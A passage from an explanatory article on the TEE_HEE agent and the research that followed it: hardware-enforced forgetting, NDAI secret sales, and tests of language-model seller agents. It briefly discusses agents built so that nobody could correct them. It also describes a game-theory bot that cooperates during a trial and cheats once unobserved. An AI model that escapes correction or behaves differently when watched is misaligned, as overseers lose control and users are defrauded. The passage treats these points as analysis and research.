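Hu and colleagues also ask who would be liable if such an agent broke the law. The developer may have given up control, the owners of the machines may not know what they are running, and courts cannot punish a program. They suggest building safeguards into the infrastructure, such as reputation systems that restrict agents with a bad record. Their interviews suggest few agents were completely independent. One developer said most agents would collapse if someone cut off their data feeds or access to a model, and Spore.fun stopped any agent whose market value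 had fallen for two weeks.

TEE_HEE largely avoided the liability problem, because identifiable people could stop it at any time and would regain the account after a week. These limits also weaken the claim that it was fully autonomous. A successor without them would be closer to what the creators called for, but nobody could correct it.

### What happened after the launch

According to ChainCatcher's *The counterattack of ETH AI Meme* (2024), speculators began trading a token called $TEE about two hours after the agent's first post, which gave its wallet address. The token's market value approached $50 million within six hours, then fell to about $20 million by 31 October, when the article was published.

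The creators denied any connection with the token, both in their post and on the agent's profile. Phala's *truth of AI Agent* also says that neither TEE_HEE nor its creators made the token, but Phala had supplied the software that ran the agent inside the TEE, so it was not a neutral observer. ChainCatcher repeated an X user's finding that the first wallet to send the agent money had also bought $TEE very early. This suggests that the buyer was quick or well informed, but does not link the token to the creators.

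In *Setting Your Pet Brick Free*, a less reliable account, Dead Chain(aka Ethereum) Anonymous User says that X suspended TEE_HEE's account after someone reported it, that this blocked access for six days, and that people had "killed" the experiment in one day. The author was promoting a rival agent with its own token and gives no evidence for the suspension, which remains unconfirmed.

Other records suggest that the project lasted longer than a day. Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, lists the last change to TEE_HEE's code on 7 November, nine days after the launch. In mid-November a hackathon team that included Sun described a new agent as running "alongside tee_hee_he". Neither record proves that TEE_HEE was posting throughout. However, the anonymous author is right that a suspension in the first week would have silenced the agent on X, and that the creators would not yet have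 had the credentials to recover the account themselves.

### TEE.CEO and later work

At the ETHGlobal Bangkok hackathon in November 2024, Sun and six other contributors, guided by Miller, built *TEE.CEO*, a playful project about an AI chief executive called Sxysama, whose two personalities run in separate TEEs. The public one rates projects that people send it on X, hands out test tokens, and uses Teleport-style delegation to gather single tweets for coordinated posting. The private one gives founders confidential advice, and the team wanted it to delete each conversation in a way that others could verify. The team built the project in 48 hours and was still developing some features when it published the description.

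In 2025, researchers published physical attacks that weakened the guarantees of the TEEs then on sale. Flashbots had already acknowledged in *Explore alternative TEE designs* that its products rely heavily on TEEs and that it needs far better ones than those commercially available. It said it aims to build a fully open TEE, which will take time. In October 2025, posts on its forum, the Flashbots Collective, included "TEEs Are The Worst They'll Ever Be" and "Why TEE.fail is bullish for BuilderNet"; TEE.fail is one of the attacks. The second title goes on to promise "hardening", so the response was to strengthen TEE-based systems and keep using them. For an agent like TEE_HEE, such attacks matter most when the people it is supposed to be independent of have access to the machine.

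Sun returned to theory in 2025. *NDAI* and "Conditional Recall" are about deliberately forgetting something and proving it, which TEE_HEE's creators said people cannot do.

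## Verifiable forgetting and the sale of secrets

### Arrow's paradox

An inventor who wants to sell an idea has to describe it, because few buyers will pay for something they know nothing about. But a buyer who has heard the description has the idea and no longer needs to pay. Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, called this a "fundamental paradox". It would disappear if sellers kept full property rights in what they disclosed, but Arrow thought no law could fully protect something so intangible. Without disclosure, buyers would have to guess the information's value, for example by paying what similar information had been worth on average, and the owners of the best secrets would rather not sell at that price.

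Economists use the term "expropriation" for using disclosed information without paying for it. In a study of 1,600 start-ups cited by Stephenson and colleagues, Gary Dushnitsky and Myles Shaver found that many never formed a relationship with an investor. They suggested fear of imitation as a reason. Patents and non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) help, but the inventor has to notice the misuse and then prove it in court.

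### Pill X

Sun and Christoph Schlegel, who studies game theory at Flashbots, spoke about a possible solution at Devcon on 15 November 2024. The talk's abstract, Devcon's *Conditional Recall* (2024), describes a fictional pill called X that erases the memories a person chooses and leaves a credible reminder that they are gone. Schlegel and Sun's *Conditional Recall* (2025), a paper dated October 2025, contains the full argument. A version of the paper probably existed by the end of 2024, since an undated Flashbots forum post, also titled *Conditional Recall*, announces both the paper and the talk and refers to 2025 as still to come.

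In the paper's main example, an American spy in Moscow wants to sell the KGB a list of other agents' names. The KGB pays through an intermediary and holds the spy while it checks the list. If the list is good, the spy keeps the money and leaves. If not, the KGB's officers take X, the spy returns the money, and they let the spy go. The KGB can also make the spy take X after a sale, so that nobody else can buy the same list.

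Game theorists describe what a player knows with information sets, which are groups of situations that the player cannot tell apart when choosing a move. Under the standard assumption of perfect recall, players never forget what they knew or did. X relaxes this assumption by merging information sets. Suppose one player chooses A or B, and a second player sees the choice and responds. The second player can normally respond differently to A and B. After taking X, the second player cannot tell A from B and has to give the same response to both.

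Schlegel and Sun assume that the other players see someone take X, that the person remembers taking it, that forgotten information never returns, and that X works only once. X affects the result only by changing what its user can do with information, and therefore what others expect. The game's payoffs stay the same.

A TEE could do the same for a software agent. The agent's program would read a secret inside the TEE, send out only the agreed result and erase everything else. The other side could use remote attestation to check in advance that the TEE was running this program. Language models suit the task because reading a text during a conversation does not change the model itself.

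Rahaman, Weiss and colleagues (2024) had already tested agents that inspect information and then forget it. *Language Models Can Reduce Asymmetry in Information Markets* describes their simulated marketplace, which sold passages from 725 research papers. Buyers' agents read a passage before deciding whether to buy it, and forgot it if they did not. These agents produced better answers than agents that saw only information such as titles. But the marketplace did the erasing, so sellers had to trust whoever ran it. Schlegel and Sun use TEEs to reduce the need for this trust, and extend the idea to games that don't involve selling information.

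### The forgetful monopolist

In one of these games, which Schlegel and Sun credit to the cryptographer Wei Dai, a single customer visits a pharmacy on two days. The customer wants one unit each day and values each unit at v. The seller knows only that v is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

A seller who remembers the first day charges 0.3, then 0.6 if the customer bought and 0.3 if not. The customer can foresee this. At v = 0.6, buying on the first day brings a gain of 0.3 and then nothing, and waiting brings nothing and then 0.3. So the customer buys on the first day only if v is at least 0.6. The seller's expected revenue is

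0.4 × (0.3 + 0.6) + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.45.

A seller who forgets charges 0.5 each day. The customer has no reason to hide a high v and buys on both days if v is at least 0.5, so the seller earns 0.5 × (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.5. The paper's totals are correct, but its formula for the seller who remembers swaps the probabilities 0.4 and 0.3, which would make the revenue 0.39.

Forgetting here substitutes for a binding promise not to raise the price. Cotton's *Can forgetful sellers be better off?* similarly finds that sellers with imperfect information about past sales may get higher prices in the long run.

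Schlegel and Sun list the example as one where forgetting leads to more efficient outcomes, but their numbers do not support this. The customer's expected gain falls by 0.075, from 0.325 to 0.25, while the seller's rises by only 0.05. Customers who value the product between 0.3 and 0.5 no longer buy it.

### Bargaining, threats and market entry

Forgetting can also protect someone from pressure. In another of the paper's examples, a buyer values a rug at $12,000 and offers $4,000, while the vendor values it at $2,000 and asks for $10,000. Both would gain at either price, but each hopes the other will take them for someone who never gives in, so they may waste a long time waiting. If the buyer visibly takes X and loses track of how long the haggling has lasted, waiting no longer puts pressure on the buyer. Schlegel and Sun construct an equilibrium in which the vendor accepts $4,000 at once.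 This saves time, but as with Kim's box, the party who can commit gets most of the benefit. The buyer gains $8,000 and the vendor only $2,000.

Sometimes forgetting helps only if a whole group does it. A mafia gang extorts a different business each day, and the owner offers a large or a small payment. Killing an owner who offers little brings the gang no direct benefit, but it frightens later owners into paying more. An owner who takes X alone is no safer, because the gang still wants to impress the others. If all the owners take X together in front of the gang, a reputation for violence loses its value, and the gang accepts small payments. This assumes that the owners think the gang is probably rational, since a reckless gang would kill them anyway. The owners must also avoid old newspapers, because in the story these report every murder.

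X can also harm someone who doesn't take it. Suppose a company is deciding whether to enter a market with one established firm. Entry is profitable only if the newcomer gets the main segment and leaves the incumbent a niche. Normally, the incumbent infers that a newcomer who paid to enter is aiming for the main segment, and gives way. But if the incumbent takes X, it cannot remember whether its rival has just entered or has always been there. If it is likely enough that the rival was always there, entry no longer reveals the rival's plans. There is then an equilibrium in which the incumbent would fight for the main segment, so the newcomer stays out.

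### When memory hurts everyone

Independent research supports the claim that a better memory can make players worse off. In *The Value of Recall in Extensive-Form Games*, Berker, Tewolde and colleagues (2024) describe Alice, who is deciding whether to trust an investment bot called Bobble with a small sum. A free trial comes first. If Bobble cheats during the trial, Alice finds out and keeps her money. If it cheats later, it takes the whole sum.

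With perfect recall, Bobble would behave well during the trial and cheat afterwards, so Alice refuses to invest. If Bobble cannot tell whether the trial is over, it cooperates throughout, because cheating might happen during the trial and end the game. Alice then invests, and both earn more. Berker and colleagues prove that giving one player perfect recall can hurt every player by an arbitrarily large factor. Memory still helps in many other games, such as blackjack. Their model assumes that Alice knows what Bobble can remember. With a real bot she would need evidence, which Schlegel and Sun want TEEs to provide.

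These examples are small enough to work out by hand, but larger ones are much harder. Finding the best strategy for a player who forgets is NP-hard. In *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested algorithms on 61 problems, and a leading commercial solver solved only tiny ones. Other algorithms were much faster but do not guarantee the best strategy.

### An NDA enforced by hardware

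*NDAI*, which Sun wrote with Stephenson, Miller and two others in February 2025, applies verifiable forgetting to the sale of an invention. The authors name frontrunning as a major inspiration, because traders also have to reveal information that others can use against them. Their procedure has five steps:

1. The buyer and the seller each delegate to an AI agent inside a TEE.
2. The buyer gives its agent a maximum budget, and the seller gives its agent the invention.
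3. The seller's agent shows the invention to the buyer's agent, and the two bargain over a price.
4. If both accept, the TEE releases the invention to the buyer and the payment to the seller.
5. If either refuses, the TEE deletes the session.

Let ω be the invention's value if the sale goes through, and α₀ω what the seller could earn from it alone. Without a TEE, the buyer would expropriate anything the seller disclosed. The seller therefore discloses nothing and gets α₀ω, and the buyer gets 0. With a TEE, both fall back on these same amounts if the talks fail. The model assumes that they split the gain from a deal equally, which gives the seller a share of

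θ = (1 + α₀)/2.

For example, if α₀ = 0.4 and ω = 0.8, then θ = 0.7, the price is 0.56, and the buyer keeps 0.24. Without the TEE, the seller would get 0.32 and the buyer nothing, so each gains 0.24.

Stephenson and colleagues prefer this to a zero-knowledge proof that an invention has a certain property, because a buyer might not know which properties to ask about. Someone looking for a forklift could receive proof that a product lifts 10,000 pounds on little fuel, and then discover that it is an elephant. An agent that sees the whole product would notice the mismatch.

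The seller still decides what the agent sees. *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026) gives an example in which a buyer puts the chance of some event at 10%. One fact would raise this to 40%, but adding a second would lower it to 20%. If the seller's reward depends on how useful the information looks on inspection, the seller does better to hide the second fact. *NDAI* avoids this by treating an invention as a quantity of value, so showing more of it always raises the price. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose letting the buyer's agent inspect and buy further information about an offer before it decides.

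### How valuable a secret can be

To guard against breaches, *NDAI* proposes splitting the secret among several TEE providers so that at least k of them would have to collude to recover it. Let p be the chance that each provider's breach is detected, and C the penalty that each pays if the plot comes to light. The colluders escape detection with probability (1 − p)^k and then share ω. They have no reason to try if ω is at most

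Φ = kC · [1 − (1 − p)^k] / (1 − p)^k.

With p = 0.2, the limit is 0.25C for one provider and about 10.3C for five. The inequality printed just before this formula is inconsistent with it, because the inequality uses p^k, the chance that every breach is detected, instead of the chance that at least one is. Under that inequality, the limit for five providers would be about 0.0016C, so adding providers would make the secret less safe.

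The formula also assumes that each breach is detected independently. If several providers use the same type of processor, one flaw could expose them all. The penalty deters only those with something to lose. A cloud company could lose its customers, but an outside attacker who found a way in would not face that loss.

An appendix estimates that the method could protect secrets worth up to about $1 billion, under assumptions it calls "somewhat ad hoc". It takes C to be $7.5 billion, based on a market forecast, and p to be 0.5%, with three of five providers needed for a breach. It also assumes that larger conspiracies are disproportionately easy to detect. If detection were independent, as in the main formula, the limit would be about $340 million.

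### Mistakes by the agents

An AI agent might also agree to a bad price. The model adds a random error to the buyer's payment, equally likely to fall anywhere from −E to E. A budget cap limits overpayment, and the seller's agent rejects any underpayment. When θ = 0.6, the buyer's expected gain reaches zero at E = 0.4 without a budget cap and at E = 0.6 with one. These errors are large compared with the average value of an invention in the model, which is 0.5.

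The paper describes the system as robust because both sides still do better than with no deal. But half of the errors are underpayments, and even a tiny underpayment ends the talks, so half of all deals fail. This contradicts the abstract's claim that the safeguards preserve most of the efficiency gains. If errors are small, a buyer could save many of these deals by adding a margin to every offer. According to the appendix, a margin helps with large errors only if θ is below 1/2, and θ is always higher than that in the main model.

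### Testing language models as sellers

The theory predicts that a seller's agent will disclose everything inside a secure TEE. In *Security awareness in LLM agents*, Bottazzi and Park (2026) tested how language models behave by giving 10 models the role of seller for each of 10 inventions under four conditions, with five runs of each combination, for 2,000 runs in total. A buyer's agent asked for full technical details, and another model scored the reply from 0 (nothing disclosed) to 1 (everything disclosed).

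| What the seller's agent was told | Mean of all models | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| It is not in a TEE | 0.303 | 0.184 | 0.629 |
| It is in a TEE | 0.445 | 0.237 | 0.750 |
| It is in a TEE, and attestation passes | 0.468 | 0.640 | 0.219 |
| It is in a TEE, but attestation fails | 0.091 | 0.091 | 0.009 |

All 10 models disclosed less after a failed attestation than they did with the claim alone. After a successful one, seven disclosed more and three disclosed less. Bottazzi and Park conclude that models reliably recognise danger but not safety. They became interested in the question after an experiment with the board game Diplomacy, in which models formed fewer and weaker alliances when they could negotiate under *NDAI*'s rules.

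The agents never ran in a TEE, and the attestations were simulated. The prompt in the 0.303 condition warned that messages might leak, so that figure is not a neutral baseline. Every prompt summarised *NDAI*, so the models had already read why disclosure was supposed to be safe. The study is not fully separate from Sun's work, since the authors thank Miller and Sun for discussions.

The procedure might still work despite the low disclosure in this experiment, because the prompt told agents to balance progress towards a deal against the risk of leaks. In *NDAI*, the inventor decides whether to trust the TEE before handing over the secret, and could then instruct the agent to disclose it. Leaving that judgement to the agent is riskier, because a dishonest host could give it a false attestation result, so some of the models' caution was reasonable.

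### Proving that no copy remains

Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, note that ordinary encrypted data can always be copied, so a certificate from its holder can show at most that one copy has been deleted. They avoid this problem by encoding the data in quantum states, which cannot in general be copied. They compare this to returning a locked safe, since whoever gives it back cannot open it later, even if the key becomes public. *Semi-Quantum Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2026) presents a method that lets people upload data from an ordinary computer, but the server storing it must still be a quantum computer.

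A TEE offers a weaker guarantee. Anyone can check that the attested program keeps no copy of the secret and sends none out, but the machine's owner can still record the encrypted message on its way in, so the program must also erase the decryption key. All of this depends on the hardware. If someone extracts the secret or the key during the session, the buyer may still have the invention even after the program deletes everything. Schlegel and Sun acknowledge that software agents could keep hidden copies unless technology prevents it.

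The result of the negotiation can also reveal information. A buyer could tell its agent to refuse only if the invention uses a certain material, and then learn from a refusal that it does. The seller could guard against this by inspecting the buyer's agent first. It is harder to hide that an invention works at all. Stephenson and colleagues give the example of the Manhattan Project, where news that a controlled nuclear chain reaction had succeeded would have helped rival programmes even without technical details. They use it to criticise zero-knowledge proofs, but an inventor who approaches a buyer about a TEE negotiation may reveal the same kind of information before the session begins.
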